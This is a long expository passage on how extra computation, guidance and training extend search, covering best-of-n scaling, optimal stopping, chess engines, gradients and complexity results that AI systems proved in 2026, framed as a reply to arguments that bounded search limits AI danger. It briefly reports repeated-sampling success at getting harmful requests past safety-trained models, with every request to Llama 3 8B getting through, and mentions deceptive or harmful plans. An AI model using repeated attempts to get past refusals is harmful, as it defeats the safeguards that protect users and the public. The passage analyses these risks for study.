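If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, it takes 999 attempts per problem to bring the average failure rate down to 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The even spread has b = 1. With b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failure rate.

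They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that safety-trained models were supposed to refuse. Most models followed a power law on the harmful requests, but requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request to that model got through within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no very hard cases to slow the average.

A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that more draws have stopped helping on any particular problem. Each unsolved problem has its own p, and its chance of being solved grows in proportion to the number of draws while that chance is small. We can infer very little from the average about one rare plan, harmful or not, unless we know how likely the generator is to propose it.

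### Returns to larger token budgets

Recent evaluations usually measure a budget in tokens, because a single attempt may contain many steps. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted success against tokens used on seven benchmarks. On the five in the table, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

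| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
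| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain looks small mainly because its budget hardly grew. Its score rose almost as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large hardly improved the score. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models. In these searches, a model could also see its earlier answers and try something different, so the searches weren't strictly blind.

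The model generating the answers affected how long extra draws kept helping. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. A plateau on a benchmark may therefore reflect what the tested models can propose rather than a limit of search itself.

A larger token budget allows more search only if the system uses it to keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still gaining at the end. In contrast, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference for one model on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. That model had reached the lower limit on only 19% of the tasks it failed. It had stopped for some other reason on the rest, so a higher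 limit couldn't help with those.

An AI system may get less from one long session than from several fresh starts. Liu and colleagues gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended tasks, such as writing faster code. At first the agents often improved faster than independent sampling would, because they could learn from their attempts, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below the 400-point line. On one packing puzzle, the best of three independent sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points using the same total number of tokens.

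Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then mostly searches for variations on it. If the variations' scores are normally distributed, going from a million variations to ten million raises the best score by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and a better initial idea could easily add more. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain the sharply diminishing returns to inference compute that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports for Elo ratings and for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

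### When a cost-conscious agent stops

People may not buy all the search they can afford, because an agent that pays for each draw should stop when the next draw is no longer worth its price. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem, known as Pandora's box, in which a searcher pays to open boxes containing unknown rewards and keeps the best reward found. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) notes that the problem looks extremely complicated but has a simple optimal rule.

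The rule is especially simple when every box has the same distribution of rewards, as with repeated draws from one generator. If the best reward so far is y, a new draw worth X adds X − y if it is better and nothing if it is worse. The agent should continue until its best reward reaches a threshold τ, at which the expected gain from one more draw equals the cost c:

E[max(X − τ, 0)] = c

Looking one draw ahead is enough to decide when to stop. The best reward found so far never falls, so the expected gain from another draw never rises. If the next draw isn't worth making, later ones won't be either.

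For an exponential tail with scale s, a draw beats τ with probability e^(−τ/s). When it does, it beats it by s on average, because an exponential tail has the same shape above any starting point. The condition becomes:

s × e^(−τ/s) = c

so τ = s ln(s/c)

Each draw then has a c/s chance of passing the threshold, and the agent needs s/c draws on average.

Suppose that the value of a slogan to a company has an exponential distribution with an average of $100, and that generating and scoring a draft costs 10 cents. The company should stop at the first slogan worth at least $691, which takes 1,000 drafts on average. If the cost per draft falls 13-fold, the annual decline in the fastest recent estimates, the company should examine 13,000 drafts on average. Its threshold rises by only $100 × ln 13, or about $256, to $947. Its average spending stays at $100, the average value of a slogan, because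 the number of drafts rises by the same factor as the cost per draft falls.

The power-law case is very different. If rewards start at m and have exponent a, the threshold and the expected number of draws are:

τ = [m^a / ((a − 1)c)]^(1/(a−1))

draws = (τ/m)^a

With a = 2, the value to hold out for simplifies to m²/c and the expected number of draws to (m/c)². Suppose slogans have this tail and the same average value of $100, so that m is $50. At 10 cents a draft, the company should hold out for a slogan worth $25,000 and expect to examine 250,000 drafts. After the price cut, it should hold out for $325,000 and expect to examine about 42 million drafts, spending 13 times as much in total. If a is 1 or less, the expected gain from another draw is infinite and the company should never stop.

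The table compares the effects of a 13-fold price cut. The normal case has no equally simple formula, so its row assumes a starting cost of 0.001 standard deviations per draw.

| Tail | Threshold | Expected draws | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | rises by 0.7 standard deviations | × 11 | falls by about a sixth |
| Exponential | rises by 2.6s | × 13 | unchanged |
| Power law, a = 3 | × 3.6 | × 47 | × 3.6 |
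| Power law, a = 2 | × 13 | × 169 | × 13 |

Cheaper draws can therefore lead a sensible buyer to spend either less on search or far more. Even the exponential case protects only temporarily if prices keep falling at this rate. A threshold that starts at 6.9s, as in the slogan example, would pass 20s in a little over five years.

### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the distribution of rewards, but in practice the agent has to estimate it from its draws. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, designed a method that makes this estimate and stops only when the best response passes a cautiously high estimate of the threshold. They tested it on 200 prompts with four language models and two evaluators. At fairly demanding quality targets, it matched ordinary best-of-n while generating 15%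 to 35% fewer responses.

Estimating the reward distribution gets harder as each draw takes less computing, because the decision to stop depends more on extreme rewards that the agent has rarely or never seen. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) applied a similar rule to optimization programs that give a different result on each run. When each run took little computing, the estimate of how well the best strategy would do probably depended mostly on a curve fitted to the tail of the distribution. That curve could predict results better than any that existed, and the rule would then never end the search. The experiments therefore needed a second rule, which ended the search once there was a 99% chance that a good enough result would already have appeared.

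The draws must also be independent. A language model that writes a thousand drafts may repeat a few ideas many times, so the buyer may get far fewer different options than they pay for. In that case, following the formula would mean buying too many draws from that generator, and the money may be better spent on a different one.

More draws also stop being useful once a better result is worth no more than the one already found. Kalayci and colleagues modeled this by treating every response in the top 1% as equally valuable. An agent with those preferences needs about 100 draws on average to find such a response, and then has no reason to continue, even if further draws take almost no compute. Many everyday tasks are probably like this, since nobody needs the best possible reply to a routine email.

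Finally, the example holds the stakes fixed while the price falls. The exponential rule depends only on s/c, so multiplying the stakes by ten changes the number of draws as much as dividing the price by ten. If s were $1 billion instead of $100, and generating and scoring each option cost $1, the rule would give a billion draws and a threshold of 20.7s without any fall in price.

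## How guided search gets far with few options

A guided search uses the scores of earlier options, or knowledge from earlier searches, to decide where to look next. It can find very good options after examining almost none of the space. Chess is a clear example because programmers have spent decades measuring how much each kind of guidance helps.

### Pruning a game tree

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. If a program looks d moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) and examines every possibility, it must score about 35^d positions. Ten times the budget therefore lets it look further ahead by:

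log 10 / log 35 ≈ 0.65 moves

Even a million times the budget adds fewer than four moves. Calculations like this make the limit on search look lasting.

Alpha-beta pruning, which several programmers invented independently in the 1950s, does better without losing any accuracy. Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three possible replies to each. The table shows how good each resulting position is for the player.

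| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 3. The program then scores the first reply to B and gets 2. B can't be worth more than 2, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program drops it. It drops C after one reply for the same reason. It has scored five positions instead of nine, and it will choose the same move as a program that scored all nine.

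The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. A program that tries C, then B, then A has to score all nine positions, because each move turns out better than the one before. With the best order throughout, looking four moves ahead in chess means scoring 2,449 positions instead of 1,500,625, and scoring ten times as many positions lets the program look about 1.3 moves further ahead instead of 0.65. The best order isn't known in advance, but rough guesses help a great deal. For example, a program can try captures first or start with the moves that did best in a shallower search. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer.

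The strongest programs also take some risks. They look less far ahead after moves that seem unpromising and skip some moves altogether, so they can miss a brilliant move that looks bad at first. In return, they have fewer moves to consider in each position:

| Moves considered per position | Moves ahead with a billion positions | Gain from ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move) | 6 | 0.65 |
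| 5.9 (equivalent to ideal pruning) | 12 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.3 |

The work still grows exponentially in every row, but with better guidance, the same increase in computing power helps up to five times as much. Forecasters who treat guidance only as a substitute for more computing power will therefore underestimate their combined effect.

### Learned judgement

Programmers wrote the early rules of thumb for chess by hand. This did not work for Go, a board game with about 250 moves per position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them from recorded games or by playing against themselves.

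AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess in the second way, starting from random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain how it works in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, so it is both generator and evaluator. The program then plays out many short continuations. At each turn it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have rarely been tried.

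AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish, as the table above suggests a program with better guidance would.

Comparing the number of positions examined overstates how much computation AlphaZero saved. Its large neural network needed far more arithmetic to judge a position than Stockfish's handwritten formula did, and it ran on four TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. But the bounded-search objection is about the number of options examined, and AlphaZero won while examining about 1/900 as many as Stockfish.

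Stockfish has changed since that match. Its developers added a small, fast neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in 2023, but they kept alpha-beta search. The release notes for Stockfish 19, from September 2026, describe training on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has now won 12 consecutive seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship. The most successful chess program today therefore combines learned judgement with a very wide search, so searching more positions is still useful even though guidance made it possible to win with few.

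### Exchanging search for training

A developer can put computing power into training a system or into letting it search longer when someone uses it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied how much they searched during play. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in search compute with no loss of playing strength, down to a minimum of one position examined.

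At that rate, a program that examines 64 positions per move could do equally well with one position if its developers trained it with about 34 times as much computation:

10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34

Developers pay for training once but pay for search every time someone uses the system, so they have a strong reason to shift work into training when a system has many users. The system would then consider fewer options per use and still get the same results.

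Jones also found that the compute needed to train a perfect player rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Each cell of a Hex board is empty or holds one player's piece, so an 8 × 8 board has at most 3⁶⁴ arrangements and a 9 × 9 board has at most 3⁸¹, about 130 million times as many. Guidance kept the increase in compute to sevenfold. Guidance greatly reduces the compute that larger problems need, but in this game the requirement still grew exponentially, and adding six rows and six columns multiplies it by almost 120,000.

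A guided search program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games, the same share a blind search would win with twice as many random tries as its rival. Jones suggests that each program may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but says the matching figures could be a coincidence.

Extra search can also make up for less training in language models, although the rate of exchange is much less steady. In the software repairs that Brown and colleagues tested, extra attempts made up for a model's weaker training, but they didn't help the Pythia models on programming contests. Search can replace training only when the generator already has some chance of proposing a good answer. Better training can also make further search more worthwhile, as it seems to have done for the newer models on FrontierMath.

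### Gradients

Training is also a search. A network with 100 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings. Its developers follow gradients to find one of the few that work well.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how steeply the score would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Testing each number separately would take at least one evaluation per number, or 100 billion for this network. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes together with about as much computation as a few evaluations, so each step uses information about every dimension of the space.

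Suppose a machine has 1,000 dials, each running from 0 to 1, and works only if every dial is within 0.01 of its correct setting. Nobody knows the correct settings, t₁ to t₁₀₀₀, but the machine displays a score:

score = −[(x₁ − t₁)² + (x₂ − t₂)² + … + (x₁₀₀₀ − t₁₀₀₀)²]

A random setting has about a 2% chance of getting any one dial right, provided that the correct setting isn't at the very end of the dial. The chance of getting them all right is:

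0.02¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹

Blind search would need about 5,600 bits of selection, which is beyond any computer that could exist. Guided search uses the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to turn every dial. If each step moves every dial a tenth of the remaining distance, they are all close enough after 44 steps. Doubling the number of dials squares the number of blind draws required, but guided search still takes 44 steps.

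Steinhardt's revised estimate for finding good plans was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. The dials show that the size of that gap alone doesn't prevent a search from succeeding, as long as the searcher can tell from the score which way to go.

Few real problems have such a convenient score. The score may have many separate peaks. Neural networks train well despite this, as Steinhardt pointed out, but the peaks may cause more trouble in other problems. Gradients also require options that can change continuously, and a plan in English changes in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another. Developers usually get around this by using the gradient to adjust the weights of the network that writes the plans, so the improvement carries over to every plan it writes afterwards.

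### Dividing the problem

Another way to avoid most of the options is to divide a problem into parts. Take the 100-word plan from the first section, with 1,000 candidate words for each position and 10³⁰⁰ possible plans. How many options a system must examine to find the best plan depends on how the words affect one another:

- If the value of each word didn't depend on the others, the system could choose the best word for each position separately, which takes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 evaluations.
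- If the value of each word depended only on the word before it, the system could work through the plan in order, keeping the best way to reach each candidate word. That takes about 100 × 1,000² = 100 million evaluations.
- If the value of every word depended on all the others in an arbitrary way, the system might have to check all 10³⁰⁰ plans.

Real plans fall somewhere between the last two cases. A builder can choose a house's windows almost independently of its plumbing, but can't choose the foundations without knowing the weight of the walls. The electrons in the physicist's example are close to the worst case, which is why physicists use approximations that are easier to divide.

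AI systems now divide work among themselves. Scientific American reports that the prompt behind one of OpenAI's successful proofs told the model to delegate tasks to as many as 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours on the problem. Sixty-four agents that all made the same kind of attempt would add only 6 bits to a blind search. Agents that each prove a different step can achieve far more, because the others can build on each finished step. Agents can also check one another's work, which helps catch false proofs.

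### Colouring the plane

Sometimes it is better to look for an idea that settles the question than to keep searching the space. A famous problem in geometry is to find the fewest colours needed to paint every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. A pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough, and ruling out smaller numbers is the hard part.

For decades, people did this by looking for finite sets of points. If a set can't be painted with four colours under the rule, four colours can't be enough for the whole plane either. A set of seven points rules out three colours. Nobody ruled out four until 2018, when Aubrey de Grey found a graph (a network of points joined by lines, here one unit long) with 1,581 points. *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) recounts that the collaborative project Polymath16 then looked for smaller graphs that rule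 out four colours and for graphs that need even more colours. Someone later got the number down to 509 points, but nobody found a graph that needed six colours.

The obvious next step was to search larger graphs with more computing power, but that search has an enormous number of options. There are about 10¹¹⁰⁵ ways just to paint 1,581 points with five colours.

OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that five colours are not enough, so the answer is six or seven. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that OpenAI had done a clever search for a larger graph, but the proof takes an entirely different approach. It has two steps:

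1. If anyone could paint the plane with five colours under the rule, there would also be a "weak measurable" colouring with five colours. In such a colouring, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, and almost no pairs of points break the rule.
2. No weak measurable colouring with five colours exists.

The first step matters because a colouring can be so irregular that its colours have no defined area, which makes it very hard to reason about. The proof averages a colouring over shifts and rotations of the plane and shows that the irregular part can be discarded, so mathematicians can use powerful tools on what remains.

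Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes that the proof contains no list of points and never produces a graph that needs six colours. An older theorem guarantees that such a graph exists, so the question was settled without finding the graph people had been looking for. The argument includes the early seven-point set but not de Grey's graph.

Part of the idea was old. According to Davies (2026), in *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable colourings*, a mathematician ruled out four colours for measurable colourings in 1981, more than 35 years before anyone did so for colourings in general. There was no known way to extend such results to colourings in general, and in 1984 another mathematician conjectured that the two kinds of colouring could require different numbers of colours.

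Davies proved that ordinary and measurable colourings need the same number of colours in four or more dimensions. In 24 dimensions, the best earlier lower bounds were 209 colours for ordinary colourings and 5,424 for measurable ones. Davies's theorem raised the bound for ordinary colourings to 5,424, and improved calculations then raised both bounds to more than 10 million. *Ordinary and measurable colorings of Euclidean three-space* (2026) settles the remaining case of three dimensions. Its team used ChatGPT 6 Astra to extract the main ideas of OpenAI's proof the day after the release.

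Gasarch calls the plane result a clear case where searching had reached its limits. That is true of the search for graphs, but the model still had to find the proof, and the finished text doesn't show how many approaches it tried first. It searched among ideas, and a single idea can rule out infinitely many colourings. An OpenAI model had already taken a similar approach to another old problem, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. It disproved the expected answer using algebraic number theory, a field that seems remote from the question.

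A forecaster who judged the colouring problem's difficulty by the number of possible graphs would have concluded that the next result was far out of reach. Any estimate of how long the size of an option space will protect people has the same weakness, because it assumes that the system will search the space the forecaster had in mind. More computing power probably did help solve the problem, but by making it possible to train a system that was better at mathematics rather than to search through more graphs.

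### Search stored in training

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, using search to choose each move. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its initial move probabilities better match the search's results, and its prediction of the outcome better matches how the game ended. The next search starts from these improved estimates and produces better results, which are used to train the network again. Over time, the network can immediately identify good moves that it once needed a search to find.

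AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to generate these practice games. During the match, AlphaZero used four TPUs for a minute per move. Ignoring differences between the chips, the practice games took almost 700,000 times as much computation as any one move in the match. Counting only the positions AlphaZero examined during a game therefore leaves out nearly all of the search behind its choice of move.

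*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took this further by removing the search at run time. The researchers used Stockfish to score 15.3 billion moves in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network to predict those scores. The network played at grandmaster level against people without looking ahead, even though choosing among about 35 legal moves is only roughly 5 bits of selection, fewer than the slogan search applies. It did not fully match Stockfish, so it still lacked some of what search provides. The researchers suggest that closing the gap may take better designs or training methods rather than just larger networks.

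The results of past searches can pass from one system to another. Stockfish's networks learned from Leela's evaluations, which the developers of Stockfish 17 called essential, and the network without search learned from Stockfish. People's choices can also store the results of search. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change to the program in tens of thousands of games, and by November 2026 these tests had used more than 20,900 years of processor time. Language models learn from text that records centuries of human trial and error, most of which required no computer.

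Little search at run time is therefore weak evidence that a system has done little optimization. In the terms of the first section, the generator supplies the missing bits, many of which it acquired through earlier search. A rule limiting how many drafts an AI system may compare would not reduce this stored optimization. If the evaluator used in training rewarded something harmful, the system might propose it in its first draft.

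### Familiar regions and blank ones

Guidance also keeps a search away from much of the space. Alpha-beta pruning skips only positions that it has proved irrelevant, but a learned generator skips whatever it rates as unlikely, and its ratings can be wrong. AlphaZero's developers added random noise to the network's move probabilities during training so that the program would sometimes try moves to which the network gave a low probability. Without such noise, a system may never learn that an option it skips is good.

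Guided search may keep many solutions ordinary. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet it independently discovered the 12 most common human openings and played them frequently. Xie examined 38 groups of mathematical results from OpenAI's October release and repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings. None of the 38 contained a new foundational theory on the scale of the greatest in modern mathematics. Xie chose these groups from 372 for their prominence and relied on AI for the first reading, so the survey is only a rough guide to how original the release was.

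The use of ordinary methods only slightly weakens the danger argument. Xie's survey includes many results that experts did not expect, and a harmful plan can combine familiar steps. Guidance makes a system less likely to come across strange options far from anything it has learned, which supports Turner's conclusion that a good generator encounters fewer deceptive plans. But this protection lasts only while the guidance stays the same, and further training can make strange options familiar.

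Guided search also needs a reading that changes as the dials get closer to correct. If the machine with 1,000 dials displayed 1 when every dial was correct and 0 otherwise, nearly every setting would have a slope of zero in every direction, and the search would again need about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ draws.

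## What complexity theory says about the limits of search

The machine displays 1 when every dial is correct and 0 otherwise, so a searcher can't tell how close a wrong setting is to the right one. Mathematicians have proved exactly how much work this kind of search takes. For most other hard problems, claims about the work required rest on conjectures. In October and November 2026, AI systems refuted several of those conjectures and proved others.

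### Searching without clues

Suppose that one of N options is marked, and that a searcher can find out whether an option is marked only by looking at it. Each failed look rules out one option and reveals nothing about the rest. If the mark is equally likely to be anywhere, a searcher who never looks at the same option twice will need an average of:

(N + 1) / 2

looks, or about half of N. No strategy improves on this, because every order of looking is as good as any other.

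An ordinary computer needs about N steps to search N options if they have no structure to guide the search. Grover's algorithm cuts this to about √N steps on a quantum computer, and in the 1990s Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do better by more than a constant factor. With a million times the computing power, an ordinary computer can therefore search a million times as many options, and a quantum computer can search a trillion times as many.

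Secret keys are a practical example of these limits. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, while a computer running on a gigawatt could erase at most 2¹²³ bits in a year. Even if it needed only one erasure per key, it could not try them all in that time. If attackers get a million times as much computing power, the cipher's designers can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key, or 40 bits if the attackers have quantum computers, which adds almost no work for the cipher's users.

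All this assumes that the searcher has no clues. A real cipher is a published procedure, and an attacker can study it for patterns that rule out many keys at once. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher lacks such patterns.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other when its results are averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose options A, B and C each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible sets of scores. One method checks A and then B. Another checks A, then checks B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each method finds a 1 within two checks in six of the eight cases. The second method uses A's score to choose its next option, but this doesn't help because A's score carries no information about the others.

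The theorem gives little support to the bounded-search objection, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern. With 1,000 options that each score 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of scores, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them has a description even 11 bits shorter than the full 1,000-bit list. Real problems usually do have patterns. If an engineer makes one beam of a bridge slightly thicker, the new bridge will probably hold about as much weight as the old one, so testing one design provides information about similar designs.

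The theorem implies that a guided search gets its advantage from knowledge of the problem. It does not limit how large that advantage can be when the problem has a pattern and the searcher knows it.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Many important problems do have patterns, but nobody knows how to exploit them fully. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula such as:

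(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w) and (not y or not z or not w)

Here, making x and z true and y false works, whatever w is. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, although each is quick to check.

Complexity theorists put a problem in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. They put it in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Since the 1970s they have known how to translate every problem in NP into 3-SAT without making it enormously larger. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP fast, so 3-SAT is called NP-hard. If such a method exists, P equals NP. Nearly all experts believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

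The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow also gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). There are far too many groups of 300 to check each one, and nobody knows a significantly faster method that always works.

Fortnow also separates the formal question from the practical one. P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs work well on the cases people care about. So even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle how much the limits on search protect people.

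### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, which, as Gwern pointed out, people seldom need to solve. Programs called SAT solvers do well on many of the formulas that engineers need to solve, including some with millions of variables. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values follow, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. In a formula with 1,000 variables, a clause that forbids one combination of values for ten of them rules out 2⁹⁹⁰ possibilities.

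Some short formulas are still too hard for these solvers. One family of them describes putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two pigeons sharing a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning CDCL uses takes exponentially many steps to show that this is impossible. A person can see it immediately by counting, and a solver with a rule for counting can prove it quickly, so this limit depends on the method of reasoning the solver uses.

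In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee tells the boss that many famous people couldn't solve the problem either. The implication was that people should give up on a problem once they found it was NP-complete. Fortnow now treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because modern tools can often solve practical cases or come close.

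Accepting a near-optimal answer can also help, but how much depends on the problem. Setting the variables of a 3-SAT formula at random satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, which happens one time in eight. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, including for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

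Guarantees can be far worse than typical results. For the travelling salesman problem with ordinary distances, a method from 1976 guarantees a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. Gasarch recounts that three researchers finally improved on this in 2020, lowering the limit from 1.5 times the shortest length to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ times. The tour of 1.9 million cities in Gwern's example was already within 0.05% of the shortest. Anyone who used the guarantee to forecast that tour's excess length would have overestimated it about 1,000-fold.

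### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, the work that 3-SAT requires grows faster than any fixed power of n, but it could still grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a more precise limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it holds that for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least:

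2^(cn)

steps on n variables. If this were true, doubling the computing power would only ever add the same fixed number of variables, 1/c, to the largest formula that a computer could be sure of solving. That is close to what people mean when they call the limit on search lasting.

The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, with a running time of about:

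2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Big-O notation hides a constant. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm ten days earlier, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input.

In OpenAI's formula, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the ratio of the exponent to n eventually shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and an assumed value of 1 for the hidden constant.

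| Number of variables, n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 100% |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 50% |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 31% |

The real algorithm does much worse than this at any size a computer could handle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best running time is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text is one on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a formula of either size.

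Other researchers soon simplified the argument. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They worked out the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT to explore and formalize them. A simpler proof might lead to faster algorithms, although Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat CDCL in practice.

The new algorithm also doesn't carry over to most other problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, and translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. If n cities became n² variables, for example, an algorithm that took far fewer than 2^(n²) steps could still take far more than 2ⁿ.

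Three weeks earlier, another widely held conjecture had been refuted in much the same way. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had long believed that the number of steps must grow essentially as n². The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the new method is twice as fast as the old one when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

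None of these algorithms lets anyone search further today, but they weaken the evidence for other limits. In a draft from about two years earlier, Gasarch had listed the reasons for believing such conjectures, and one was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. However, people's failure to find a faster method turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI systems could find one.

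Gasarch finds the case for P ≠ NP stronger than the case for the conjectures that turned out to be false, because a fast method for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in NP, and no comparable theorem supported those conjectures. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he cut his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after the hypothesis failed.

Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement, that for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. More computing power could then increase the size of solvable problems much further. Suppose a computer can handle 10,000 variables and then becomes a million times as powerful. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, it can handle 20 more variables. If the work grows as 2^√n, it can handle about 4,400 more.

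### New proofs of hardness

AI also strengthened some of the limits. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, concerns equations such as:

x − y = 3 (mod p)

where "mod p" means that the numbers wrap around after p, like hours on a clock. If one assignment satisfies every equation, finding it is easy. Someone can choose a value for x, calculate y, follow the equations to the other variables, and start again with another x if this fails. A few bad equations ruin that method. In an abstract that Aaronson posted, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes the result: when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1%, provided that p is large enough.

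This settles how well fast methods can approximate many other problems. In Max Cut, the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A fast method known since the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard.

If P differs from NP, there is a permanent boundary between 87.8% and 88% of the best possible cut. But a plan that needs only 85% gets no harder, and a plan that needs 95% may still succeed if its particular network is an easy one.

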